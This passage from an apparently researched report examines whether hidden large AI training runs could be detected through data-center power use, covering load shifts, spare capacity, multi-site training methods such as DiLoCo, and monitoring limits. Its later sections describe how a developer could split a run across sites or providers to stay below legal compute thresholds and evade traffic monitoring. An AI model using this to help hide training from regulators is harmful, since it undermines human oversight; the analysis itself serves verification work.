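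The increase is much larger if the operator had already packed its requests onto as few servers as possible and left the others idle, as in Vercellino and colleagues' simulated serving center. When the operator reassigns a busy server to training, its requests move to an idle one. The load therefore rises by the difference between serving and training plus nearly the whole difference between idling and serving. In the example, this brings the total increase close to the 85 MW of the idle case, even though the reassigned chips were busy.

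So a small rise in load is most likely if the displaced service left the campus or if the remaining chips were already on and lightly used. A verifier who knew only that the 100,000 chips had been serving users could not tell which row of the table applied.

### The daily shape of the load

Moving chips to training can also change when the campus uses power, because demand for serving varies by hour and day. Vercellino and colleagues' serving center, whose demand was patterned on Azure's, got busier after 9 a.m. and quieter after 10 p.m., and drew more power on weekdays than on weekends. In Wilkins and colleagues' simulation, the daily peak load was 19% above the average.

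Training draws roughly level power from day to day, with interruptions, rather than following users' waking hours. In the fine-tuning runs that Wang and colleagues recorded, for instance, computation largely paused whenever the software saved a copy of the model, and power fell nearly to that of a GPU that is loaded and waiting. Short pauses like these mostly average out in the 15-minute readings of a typical smart meter.

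At the example campus, the increase would so depend on the time of day. At 0.8 kW each, the 100,000 serving chips average 88 MW including cooling and losses. With a 19% swing, they would reach 105 MW in the afternoon, only 5 MW less than they draw in training. If they fell equally far below the average at night, to 71 MW, the switch to training would raise the night load by 39 MW. A verifier with hourly readings should therefore compare each night with earlier nights. The yearly peak, which utilities often care about more, would barely change.

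A flatter load is still weak evidence of training, because a center serving users can also have a flat load, for example when it is full. In Vercellino and colleagues' simulations, the daily pattern was clear when servers were busy 40% or 60% of the time but faded at 80%, because the servers spent much of the day at their limit.

Batch inference, in which a model works through stored requests that nobody is waiting for, can run all night at high power. *WattGPU* (2026), which covers 42 language models, finds that this work keeps most GPUs close to 100% utilization and close to their rated power, whichever model is running. At the university that Lei and colleagues monitored, batch inference jobs spent 12% of their time loaded but inactive, almost the same as the 13% for training. If the reassigned chips had been doing batch inference, an hourly meter might therefore show almost no change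 in either the average load or its daily pattern.

Operators also have an ordinary business reason to mix serving and training. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a shared pool of GPUs in which users' requests have priority and batch training jobs use the rest. As its title indicates, this smooths the total load. Training takes over chips when user demand falls at night, so the total shows much less of the daily rhythm than serving alone would. On such a campus, training was part of the load from the start, so a verifier would be looking for a change in the proportion of training to serving.

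Training load isn't always flat, either. Research on AI models involves many short jobs, which people tend to submit during the day. Vercellino and colleagues based their simulated training center on job records from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, where submissions rose after 8 a.m. and peaked after 4 p.m. The center's load followed the same daily pattern when its servers were busy 40% or 60% of the time. A daily rise and fall in electricity use therefore doesn't prove that a campus is serving users.

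A data center's electricity use can also change for reasons unrelated to users because of agreements with electric utilities. According to Patel and colleagues, Google reported in March 2026 that it had contracted 1 GW of demand response with American utilities, meaning that it will reduce its data centers' load when the grid is short of power. One established way to do this is to delay training and batch inference. A pause in a training run could then look the same on the meter as a response to the grid, unless the verifier also had the utility's record of when it asked for a reduction.

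The daily swing in a campus's load is more useful as evidence that chips have not moved to training. If the load keeps swinging by the same number of megawatts as before, the chips there are probably still serving about as many users. A training run would still be possible, because other chips on the campus could have absorbed the requests, but it would be less likely that the operator had simply taken 100,000 chips away from serving users.

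### The service that training displaces

Chips cannot answer users while they are training a model, so moving many of them to training might visibly affect the service. A provider that runs short of chips can limit how many requests customers send, let answers slow down, or rent more chips. Each of these leaves evidence that can be found without measuring electricity use.

How much users would notice depends on how busy the servers already were. If the 300 MW campus did nothing but serve users at 0.8 kW per accelerator, it would have about 340,000 accelerators, and the example run would take nearly a third of them. Vercellino and colleagues simulated data centers in which a server turns away requests that would otherwise take longer than about 10 seconds to answer. A center whose servers were busy 60% of the time failed to answer 3% of its requests. When requests rose by half, which has the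 same effect as removing a third of the servers, it failed to answer 15%. But a center whose servers were busy only 40% of the time could lose a third of them and still turn away only about 3% of requests.

Slower answers are another possible sign. Lei and colleagues served requests from an Azure coding service on eight GPUs, then concentrated the work on four. The time within which 95% of requests were answered rose by 80%. An outsider can measure response times by using a service. However, answers also slow down when a product becomes popular or its developer releases a larger model, and both happen often.

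These signs are easiest to see if a campus's users depend on it alone, but a hyperscaler can send most requests to other campuses. The loss would be about 2.5% if spread over all of Google's AI chips, which might not slow answers noticeably. Using smaller models for more of the easy requests, as Patel and colleagues propose for saving power, would also offset some of the loss.

A developer with fewer chips can spare fewer for training. By Epoch AI's estimates, the example run would have taken 11% or 12% of the computing OpenAI was using to serve around one billion users at the end of 2025. Losing that much would make it difficult to meet demand at busy hours.

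New chips would soon fill the gap, though. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI started 2025 with 386,000 H100-equivalents and added about 113,000 more each month on average. The company could have replaced the chips used for the example run with less than one month's additions. From outside, the run might then look like new capacity arriving a few weeks late.

Renting replacement chips leaves better evidence, because the supplier also keeps records of the contract. But such deals are too common for one alone to suggest a hidden run. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and SpaceX now rents chips to Google as well as Anthropic. A verifier would need to know what the rented chips were for, and whether the developer's own chips were still serving as many users as before.

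## How much spare power existing data centers hold

A campus can take on a training run only if its electrical equipment can carry the extra load. The 300 MW campus in the last example needed between 0 and 85 MW more. If its average load is the usual 60–80% of its capacity, its capacity is between 375 and 500 MW. A rise of 22 MW would fit easily, but a rise of 85 MW would not fit if the capacity were 375 MW, which leaves only 75 MW spare.

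Nearly every data center has some spare power, but how much depends on which figures one compares. Besides provisioned power and average load, these include rated power (the maximum that manufacturers state for the installed equipment) and peak power (the highest load the building has drawn).

### The gaps in a 100 MW building

As an example, a building might have 100 MW of provisioned power and contain only H100 servers, all training one model. Its operator first sets power aside for equipment failures. *Flex* (Zhang, Kumbhare and colleagues, 2021) describes a Microsoft design in which four backup power units share the load of a server room. If one fails, its load moves at once to the other three, so in normal operation none may carry more than three quarters of its capacity. A quarter of the provisioned power, 25 MW here, is therefore used only during failures and maintenance, which put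 a power supply out of service for about 41 hours in an average year. Across the industry, the reserve ranges from 10% to 50%.

Suppose the operator fills the other 75 MW according to the manufacturer's ratings. These ratings are deliberately cautious, because manufacturers typically add up the worst case for every component. For example, the H100 server that Latif and colleagues measured peaked at about 8.4 kW, 18% below its 10.2 kW rating. The laboratory had provided 70 kW of capacity for each rack of five such servers, which together would draw at most about 42 kW. The researchers concluded that a sixth server would fit without reducing the laboratory's planned safety margin.

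| Level | Power | Gap from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Provisioned power | 100 MW | |
| Left after the reserve, filled by rating | 75 MW | 25 MW |
| Highest measured load | 62 MW | 13 MW |
| Median load while training a language model | 58 MW | 4 MW |
| The same with half the servers installed | 29 MW | 29 MW |

Filled this way, the building holds about 53,000 H100s, allowing for cooling at a PUE of 1.1. An operator that kept no reserve and planned by measured peak power use could fit about 87,000 in it. A verifier who knows only that a building has 100 MW can therefore estimate its accelerator count only very roughly.

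The situation in the last row of the table is common, because operators build for future demand and install servers in stages. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, reports in its *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) that data centers due to start between 2022 and 2024 drew only 49.8% of the power their developers had requested. Some of that gap is probably due to developers requesting more power than they expected to need, rather than to servers that haven't been installed yet.

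The load drops further when a building runs many separate jobs, because the jobs rarely all peak together. Zhang and colleagues looked at 128 fully allocated Microsoft server rooms in September 2020. The rooms peaked at 65–80% of the power left after the reserve, which would be 49 to 60 MW in the example building. On nights and weekends, their loads were another 15–19% lower.

Some power is also stranded in pieces too small to use. *Power Provisioning for a Warehouse-sized Computer* (Fan, Weber and Barroso, 2007) gives the example of a 2.5 kW circuit that can feed only four 520-watt servers, which leaves 17% of its capacity unused. The same happens with switchboards and whole rooms. Ardestani and colleagues found that uneven rack placement stranded 5–10% of the power at Meta's 150 MW site.

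### How operators use up the spare power

Unused power capacity is expensive because a data center costs far more to build than to supply with electricity. Operators therefore oversubscribe, meaning they install equipment whose combined rated power exceeds the provisioned power.

Fan and colleagues followed groups of up to 15,000 Google servers for about six months. Clusters of thousands of busy, well-tuned machines peaked 7–16% below the sum of the machines' individual peaks. For a whole data center with mixed work, the gap was almost 40%. The researchers used measured maximums instead of manufacturers' ratings, so the gap came entirely from machines peaking at different times.

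The operator then adds servers until the expected peak comes close to the limit, and monitors the load in case it rises higher than expected. *Dynamo* (2016), by Wu, Deng and colleagues, describes how Facebook did this throughout its data centers. A circuit breaker tolerates a small overload for longer than a large one. Facebook's row-level panels could carry a 10% overload for about 17 minutes, but a main switchboard could trip after two minutes at only 5%. Earlier researchers had proposed taking readings every few minutes, which was too slow for this equipment, so the Dynamo system took them every few seconds.

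When a limit is near, the software caps power by slowing the processors. Dynamo prevented 18 potential outages in six months and let Facebook fit 8% more servers into one data center. Google and Microsoft had similar gains with ordinary cloud servers. According to *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026), Google gained 9–25% by slowing batch jobs before anything that users were waiting for. Microsoft raised its safe level of oversubscription from about 6% to about 12% by predicting which customers' virtual machines could tolerate a slowdown (Kumbhare, Azimi and colleagues, *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms*, 2020).

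Operators have also started to use the reserve. Zhang and colleagues' Flex system lets them fill the whole 100 MW with servers. If a power unit fails, Flex quickly slows or shuts down less critical servers. In a design with a 25% reserve, this makes room for 33% more servers. Microsoft's *Power Efficiency and Sustainability* reports that by June 2023 the company had power capping on millions of servers and had cut the reserve to zero in its most modern data centers. A new data center may therefore not have the 25 MW gap shown in the table.

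### Why training leaves less room than serving

The figures for ordinary cloud servers do not apply to AI servers. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024) examined production clusters that ran language models at a large cloud provider. The training clusters peaked at 97% of their provisioned power and the inference clusters at 79%. At those rates, a building with 100 MW provisioned for such servers would have 3 MW spare at peak if they were used for training and 21 MW if they were used for inference.

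Individual servers peaked at similar power levels in training and inference. But in inference, each server peaks when it processes a new prompt, and prompts reach different servers at different times. In a training run, all the accelerators peak together because they go through each iteration in step. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes GPUs that run close to their rated power while computing and close to idle while communicating. A training cluster's average load can therefore be well below its peak, but the operator cannot use the difference to power more servers, because the next peak is seconds away.

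Two differences in method may explain why the 97% is higher than the H100 server's maximum of 83%. Latif and colleagues compared their server's power draw with its rating, while Patel and colleagues compared their clusters' draw with provisioned power, which may already have been set below the ratings. Patel and colleagues also recorded power every two seconds, which catches more of the short peaks than the once-a-minute readings Latif and colleagues took.

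Patel and colleagues then designed POLCA, a system for oversubscribing inference clusters, and simulated it on a row of 40 servers, each with eight A100s (the generation before the H100). They tuned it on one week of 2023 records from a production cluster and tested it on the following five weeks. When the row reaches 80% of its provisioned power, POLCA lowers the clock speed of accelerators doing low-priority work. At 89%, it slows them further and, if that is not enough, slightly slows high-priority work too. As a last resort, it brings every GPU almost to a halt within five seconds.

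The threshold is 89% because power can keep rising before a command to the GPUs takes effect. A cloud provider usually cannot control GPUs from inside a customer's virtual machine, and commands from outside took up to 40 seconds to work. In the production records, power rose by as much as 11.8% of the provisioned amount in that time. With these settings, the row could hold 52 servers instead of 40, or 30% more, and still meet its response-time targets.

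An operator that runs its own models can react faster. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) gives a delay far below 40 seconds on Nvidia's B200 for software running on the server itself. At Meta's site, servers apply a new power limit in under a second.

Meta's site is the best recent evidence that operators can reduce spare power in a training data center too. The components of one of its GB200 racks could draw a combined 72.1 kW, but Meta provisioned only 49.2 kW per rack. It also planned for 2.7 MW of computing equipment on each main switchboard, up from 2.5 MW at earlier sites. After measuring the real load, its engineers raised the limit per GPU from 960 to 1,020 watts. They then added software called Dimmer, which averages power over seven seconds and starts slowing GPUs when a switchboard or panel nears 97% of its limit.

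Dimmer made the cluster about 2% faster by letting GPUs use power that would otherwise have stayed in reserve. Even that small gain was worth pursuing for Meta, whose engineers describe electricity supply as a tighter constraint than accelerator supply. A company this short of power is unlikely to leave tens of megawatts unused next to working accelerators.

### How full data centers are now

Published utilization figures range from about 50% to 97%, mostly because they divide by different things.

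| Facilities | What the figure compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centers (Epoch AI) | Average load with capacity | 60–80% |
| Data centers in Virginia, 2025 | Average load with peak load | about 90% |
| Microsoft cloud rooms, 2020 | Peak load with power left after the reserve | 65–80% |
| Language-model inference clusters | Peak load with provisioned power | 79% |
| Language-model training clusters | Peak load with provisioned power | 97% |
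| Texas data centers due in 2022–2024 | Load with power requested | 49.8% |

The Virginia figure comes from *Data Center Forecasting* (Blackwell, 2025), a presentation by the head of the data center practice at the utility Dominion Energy Virginia. The consultancy E3 (2026) gives a range of 80–90% for data centers in general. Utilities call this ratio the load factor. A high load factor shows that the load is steady, not that the building is full. A half-empty building that averages 45 MW and peaks at 50 MW still has a load factor of 90%.

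Combining two rows gives an estimate of the power that a typical AI building never uses. If a 100 MW building averages 60 to 80 MW and has a load factor of 90%, it peaks at 67 to 89 MW, which leaves 11 to 33 MW unused even at the peak. The estimate is rough because the Virginia data centers mostly predate the AI boom and may have steadier loads than AI buildings.

Not all AI data centers are run as efficiently as Meta's. *GPU power management is a work in progress* (Smolaks, 2025), an analysis for the Uptime Institute, finds that GPU-heavy servers have many of the inefficiencies of ordinary corporate computing, including underused infrastructure and high power draw when idle. The 97% figure also comes from clusters at one provider, with accelerators that are now several generations old. No operator has published an equally direct measurement for a whole fleet in 2025 or 2026.

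### What the spare power could run

At 1.1 kW per H100, the 21 MW of spare power in a 100 MW inference building would supply about 19,000 accelerators, a fifth of what the example run needs. A hyperscaler with dozens of such buildings has enough spare power for the whole run several times over, but that alone doesn't show that it could be hiding one.

But to use the spare power, an operator would have to buy 19,000 accelerators, have them delivered and install them, which would leave separate records. In 2016, Facebook's racks had a power supply of 12.6 kW each, about a quarter of what Meta now provisions for a GB200 rack. An operator would also have to rewire a hall built for such racks before it could hold modern AI servers at normal density.

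Cooling need not be a major obstacle. Meta put its GB200s, which need liquid cooling, into data centers designed for air cooling by placing two extra cooling racks beside each computing rack. The extra racks took up floor space but added only 3% to the power budget for servers.

The network is harder to set up at short notice. Each pair of GB200 racks at Meta's site needs switches that draw another 11 kW to connect it to the rest of the cluster. The site had enough power for 86,000 GPUs, but Meta installed about 83,000, partly because its switches had too few ports for more. Moving an AI rack after installation means laying much of its optical fiber again, so Meta's engineers ruled out moving racks, even where doing so would have evened out the load.

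Spare power is also scattered. Meta's site has 60 main switchboards, each with an average of 160 kW to spare. That adds up to 9.6 MW, but each switchboard could feed only three more racks. If the site had space and network ports for all 180 racks, they would hold about 6,500 GB200 GPUs. Meta estimates that a GB200 does the work of 2.4 H100s, so these GPUs would provide about 16% of the example run's computing capacity.

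An undeclared run is more realistic on accelerators that are already installed and connected. Spare power does matter here, because training usually draws more than serving, and oversubscription can leave too little power for training. If all 52 servers in the POLCA row switched to training and peaked as high as the servers in the training clusters, they would need 126% of the row's provisioned power. The operator could still train on them, more slowly, by capping each accelerator's power. Meta projected that cutting the GB200's power from 1,200 to 900 watts would slow training by 12%.

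For a verifier, 20 MW of unused supply is weak evidence of hidden training. An inventory listing 20,000 accelerators with no declared use would be much stronger evidence, even if the building had no spare power.

### What the size of a grid connection rules out

A grid connection limits how much computing a site can do. If it supplies at most 100 MW, the site can use no more than 240 GWh in 100 days. The example run on H100s needs 264 GWh, so it could not have taken place there in that time, even if the building did nothing else. This holds only if the site uses no other source of electricity. Data centers normally have backup generators, so a verifier would have to check that nobody was running them for months.

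The limit also depends on the hardware. At the efficiency NVIDIA specifies for Rubin, the example run's computation would need about 62 MW, so a 100 MW connection would no longer rule out the run.

Contracts and applications give a much looser limit than equipment already in operation. In a planning document for its regional grid operator, Dominion Energy reports that it had signed contracts for 47 GW of data center capacity by July 2025 but expects demand of only 16.6 GW by 2046. About 30 GW of the contracts cover only engineering studies. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that large users in Texas had applied for 446 GW by April 2026, while those already operating accounted for 5.9 GW.

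ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview June 2026* (2026) counts each operating site by the highest load it has ever drawn. For a verifier checking past activity, this peak is a tighter limit than the size of the connection. If a site with a 300 MW connection has never drawn more than 50 MW, nobody has done a 110 MW run there. The record would have to be recent, though, because a site that is still being filled can double its load within months.

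Below the limit, very different work can produce the same load. In the 100 MW building, 53,000 H100s would draw about 58 MW while training a model. Ordinary cloud servers in the same building would also draw about 58 MW if they peaked as high as those in Microsoft's busier rooms did in 2020.

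## Training one model across several data centers

A site's grid connection or highest recorded load can rule out a 110 MW run at that site alone, but a company can also train one model at several sites at once, with each supplying only part of the power. How practical this is depends mostly on how much data the sites have to exchange.

### How sites share a run

In each training step, the accelerators process a batch of data and calculate the gradient, the set of changes to the parameters that would improve the model's predictions. The usual way to divide the work between sites is data parallelism, in which each site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The sites then exchange gradients and all apply the average, so the copies are identical when the next step begins.

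Developers can also divide the model itself. Each group of accelerators can hold some of its layers, or several accelerators can share the arithmetic within one layer. In both methods, accelerators exchange intermediate results during each training step, so developers mostly use them within a single data center.

With data parallelism, the amount each site sends per step depends on the model's parameter count, not on how much data the site has processed. Processing more data per step therefore reduces the amount sent per training example.

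### A design for 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a hypothetical 10 GW run that uses this method and would draw about 90 times as much power as the example run. The data centers would be near 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of optical fiber would connect the data centers.

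In 100 days, the sites would do 5 × 10^28 FLOP to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Epoch AI assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, which means about 1.8 million steps of just under 5 seconds each. It allows 250 milliseconds per step for the sites to exchange data. Even if the accelerators stopped computing during each exchange, training would take only 5%, or five days, longer.

A signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fiber. Each site also has to send its neighbor 72 trillion 16-bit numbers, or about 1.15 petabits (million billion bits). At 6 petabits per second, that takes about 190 milliseconds, so the exchange fits in the time available. This connection would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates the whole network would cost only $410 million. That is less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data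 centers, excluding chips.

The weakest assumption is the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from research on smaller runs. The largest batches used to train DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, had 63 million tokens. With batches that small, the 10 GW run would need 17 times as many steps, and each would take about 0.27 seconds. The exchange would then take almost as long as the computation. A faster network would shorten the exchange, but not the 24 milliseconds of travel time, which alone would take up 9% of each step.

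Under Epoch AI's rules for model and batch size, the example run would train a model with about 6 trillion parameters in steps of about 16 seconds. To limit the delay to 5%, neighboring sites would need a connection of about 120 terabits per second (Tbps), or 2% of the capacity in the 10 GW design.

### Exchanging updates less often

Researchers at Google DeepMind have developed methods that need far less capacity. The first, DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication), dates from 2023. Each site trains its copy of the model by itself for a number of steps. The sites then work out how far each copy has moved since the last exchange and take the average:

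average change = (1/M) × Σ (parameters at the last exchange − site m's parameters now)

Here M is the number of sites. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, uses this average to update the shared parameters, carrying over some of the direction of earlier updates. Every site then continues from the updated parameters. The researchers found that updating the parameters this way produces much better models than just averaging the copies.

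Exchanging data every 24 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic 24-fold, but the data still travels in bursts. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version of DiLoCo, spreads the traffic out by dividing the parameters into groups and exchanging one group at a time while training continues.

In both versions, a slow site still holds up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this constraint. Each group of accelerators trains at its own pace, and a central program collects parameters from the groups that are ready. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, then sends the updated parameters back.

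The researchers compared this method, using eight groups, with ordinary data parallelism on models of up to 9 billion parameters and found about equal results. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks with the new method and 70.1% with the old one. The gaps were larger after identical further training. The model trained with the new method scored lower on a knowledge test (18.6% against 21.4%) and higher on a mathematics test (35.4% against 23.8%).

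The table shows each method applied to the example run. The last row uses the researchers' settings of 24 parameter groups, each exchanged once every 24 steps.

| Method | What each site sends | Connection needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | All parameters, every step | 120 Tbps | Up to 5% more time |
| DiLoCo | All parameters, every 24 steps | 5 Tbps | Up to 5% more time, possibly some extra computation |
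| Streaming or Decoupled DiLoCo | One group of parameters, every step | 0.25 Tbps | Possibly some extra computation |

The extra computation is uncertain because nobody has published a run of this kind near the size of the example run. The largest run listed in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) is Covenant-72B, which took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The example run would take about 700 times as much.

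Companies also have an ordinary reason to use these methods even where fast connections are available. In large clusters some chip is always failing, and with ordinary data parallelism each failure interrupts the whole run. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 150,000 chips that each failed once a year on average. Useful work took up 88% of the time with data parallelism and 98% with eight independent groups of chips.

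### What companies do now

Google and OpenAI have trained frontier models across more than one data center. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.5 as examples but note that the distances between the data centers are not public. According to the notes in *multicluster training*, each of Google's superpods, which are large groups of TPUs, holds one copy of the model, and the superpods train in step with each other within and across data centers.

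Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four neighboring buildings, possibly all on one campus. In that case, a single grid connection might still have carried the whole load. NVIDIA has tested training over a much longer distance, using a 340-billion-parameter model and two data centers 1,000 km apart.

Microsoft has gone furthest in building data centers to train one model across states. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes two of its Fairwater sites, which share a dedicated network with 120,000 miles of fiber. Microsoft says that several sites can work on one training job, with all their GPUs updating the model at the same time. It built the second site so far from the first because land and power were available there. It plans to use the sites together for jobs too big for one site, and to support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. Microsoft does not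 name a finished model that it trained this way.

Meta has concentrated its newest computing in one region but is also building connections to others. Its Prometheus cluster in Ohio is spread over several buildings and will reach 1 GW when complete. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) presents the cluster's first phase as part of the infrastructure behind Meta's Muse models. According to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), the network that joins the buildings can also connect regions, with a capacity of 16 to 48 Pbps between each pair. Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* reports that Meta plans to spread AI work over regions hundreds of kilometers apart. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) describes networks Meta has built for such distances.

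In April 2026, Google DeepMind announced a real test of Decoupled DiLoCo over long distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The connections between regions carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centers can provide. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods over the same kind of connection.

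Smaller companies can now buy access to clusters that span data centers. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a service that presents the GPUs in two data centers 83 km apart as one cluster. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are all working on networks to join AI clusters across regions.

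Epoch AI expected most companies to choose one large campus if they could, because every extra site adds permits, engineering work and connections that can fail. Many existing campuses could supply the 110 MW that the example run needs, so splitting it would be harder to explain than splitting a 10 GW run. But a company might not have 100,000 free accelerators in one place, and Douillard mentions the ability to use spare chips wherever they are as an advantage of the new method. A split run is therefore not suspicious in itself.

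### The share at each site

If five campuses, each with an average load of 300 MW, split the example run equally, each contributes 20,000 accelerators that draw 22 MW, or 7% of the campus's load. If those accelerators were previously serving users at 80% of their training power, each campus's load rises by only 4.4 MW, or 1.5%. The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of campuses with the same average load.

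| Campuses | Load of the run at each | Share of campus load | Rise if the chips were serving users | Share of campus load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 MW | 37% | 22 MW | 7.3% |
| 2 | 55 MW | 18% | 11 MW | 3.7% |
| 5 | 22 MW | 7.3% | 4.4 MW | 1.5% |
| 10 | 11 MW | 3.7% | 2.2 MW | 0.7% |
| 23 | 4.8 MW | 1.6% | 1.0 MW | 0.3% |

A rise of 4.4 MW is small compared with ordinary changes in the campus's electricity use. If the campus grew as fast as Google's data centers did in 2025, its use would rise by that much in about two weeks.

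Microsoft's Wisconsin site is a real campus of similar size. Epoch AI estimates that it has the equivalent of 446,000 H100s and 369 MW of power for computing equipment. One fifth of the example run would use 4.5% of those chips.

Splitting a run also weakens the evidence from grid connections, since even a 100 MW connection could supply a fifth of the example run. To rule out a split run, a verifier would have to show that the combined capacity of every site the company could link is below 110 MW. For a hyperscaler, the total is far higher.

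Splitting the run barely changes the company's total energy use. If the exchanges made the run 5% longer, it would use at most another 13 GWh, or 0.03% of what Google's data centers used in 2025. Making up for less efficient training with extra computation could add more. In one of Rahman's simulations, a run split over seven small sites achieves only what a single site would with 60% of the computation. Google DeepMind's results with eight groups suggest a smaller loss, although benchmark scores are a coarse measure of it. Even at 60%, the example run would need an additional 176 GWh, for a total of 440 GWh, and that increase would be less than the possible rounding error in Google's annual total.

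### What a verifier could still look for

The exchange creates traffic between sites. A rate of 120 Tbps would be extraordinary on most networks, but less than 1% of capacity on a connection like Meta's. If the sites used Decoupled DiLoCo, the traffic would be 0.25 Tbps, which would fit on a single channel of a modern fiber, since each channel typically carries 0.8 Tbps.

The verifier would also need the operator's help to measure this traffic, because it runs over private fiber, and Meta encrypts the connections between its regions. Kryś and colleagues suggest looking at how much data a group of chips exchanges and with which addresses. But they note that INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Rahman judges that a determined developer could probably defeat traffic monitoring and calls for more research. Neither paper tests detection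 on real traffic.

Simultaneous changes in load at several sites are another possible sign. Suppose the load at each of the five campuses varies randomly by 6 MW from day to day, after allowing for the usual daily and weekly patterns. A rise of 4.4 MW at any one campus would be too small to distinguish from this variation. Across all five, the rise would total 22 MW. If the campuses varied independently, their combined load would vary by only about 13 MW, because some of the variation would cancel out. The combined rise would therefore be easier to detect.

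This works much less well if the verifier does not know which campuses to combine. Amazon's 149 built or planned campuses in the United States can be combined into about 570 million groups of five. Electricity use would rise together in some of those groups by chance. It could also rise at many campuses at the same time for an ordinary reason, such as the delivery of a new generation of chips.

Sudden drops in power could be more distinctive. If the sites exchange updates at every step, a failure at one soon leaves the accelerators at the others waiting, and power falls at all of them within seconds. User demand in different regions rarely falls that abruptly. A verifier would need synchronized readings from all the sites every few seconds, and would have to rule out other shared causes, such as a grid disturbance. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes batteries and software that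 smooth the power swings of large jobs, which could make the drops smaller.

With Decoupled DiLoCo, the other sites would keep training. In the simulation with 150,000 chips and eight groups, at least one group was always running. Groups can also join or leave during a run. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this by starting with four groups and temporarily adding up to 12 more, as if chips became free at night. Training took 38% less time, and the model scored about the same. At a campus that contributed only at night, the load from training would rise and fall each day instead of staying high for the whole run. There appears to be no published test of whether meters at several sites can reveal a shared training run, with either kind of exchange.

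Records of the training work are a more promising way to link the sites. Someone has to assign accelerators at every site to the run, give each site its share of the data and combine the results. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo software tracks how many steps each group of accelerators has taken and how much data it has processed, and can log a run in enough detail to replay it. Google designed these records to help recover from failures and find errors, not for outside audits. But if an auditor could obtain similar records from an operator, the records would connect sites whose electricity use gives no sign of a common job.

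### One provider or several

A company's central job scheduler can have a record of the whole run. Microsoft's network, for instance, is built to assign AI work dynamically across its sites. If a verifier can see the company's complete scheduler records, a run across five campuses is no harder to find than a run on one.

This changes if the developer rents from several unrelated providers, because each provider's records then show only its own part of the run. Kryś and colleagues call dividing a run this way to avoid oversight "compute structuring". If the example run were split equally over five providers, each would handle 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The whole run exceeds the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, but no single provider would have a record of a run that large.

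AI developers commonly rent from several providers, so a developer splitting a run would look like an ordinary large customer to each one. Kryś and colleagues argue that a split run will be difficult to detect unless providers share information about their customers' work. They consider the methods for checking customers and monitoring workloads too immature for this. Their paper is a policy analysis, and they are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt a split run.

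The developer would still have records of the whole run, because it coordinates the work. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organization coordinates many sites, from decentralized training, in which volunteers or companies contribute chips and nobody is in charge. A fully decentralized run may have no central record. Nobody had achieved one by 2025, and the models that startups had trained across continents had only about 10 billion parameters. Kryś and colleagues expect hyperscalers to stay ahead.

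Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulates training divided among even smaller sites. In the simulations, a regulator requires registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, as a proposed international agreement would. A well-funded developer responds by using many separate sites within that limit. The sites have ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second, and training may take up to two years. A site with 16 H100s would draw about 18 kW, far too little to stand out on a utility's network.

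The simulator multiplies the amount of computation by several efficiency factors. Exchanging updates infrequently loses 2–10% of the computation, and compressing them loses about 1%. The biggest loss usually comes from averaging many copies that have learned different things, which leaves between 15% and 90% of the computation's value. A separate adjustment accounts for the limited memory at each site, because of which the developer must train a smaller model for longer than is ideal.

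| Threshold | Computation | Cost of hardware | Well-planned run at one site that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed international agreement | 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Passing the lower thresholds is cheap in these simulations, but at 10^26 FLOP it takes billions of dollars of hardware to produce a model that a single site could match with about a fifth of the computation. The results for the largest runs are the least certain, because Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. The data needed for the largest runs also may not exist.

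A hyperscaler using a few large campuses with fast connections would avoid most of these losses. But its accelerators are in known buildings, and it bought them from a handful of suppliers. Rahman considers chip registries, whistleblower programs and inspections the most effective countermeasures, partly because a divided run needs more chips than a concentrated one. All three can work even if electricity use at each site looks normal.

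## What published energy reports reveal about single workloads

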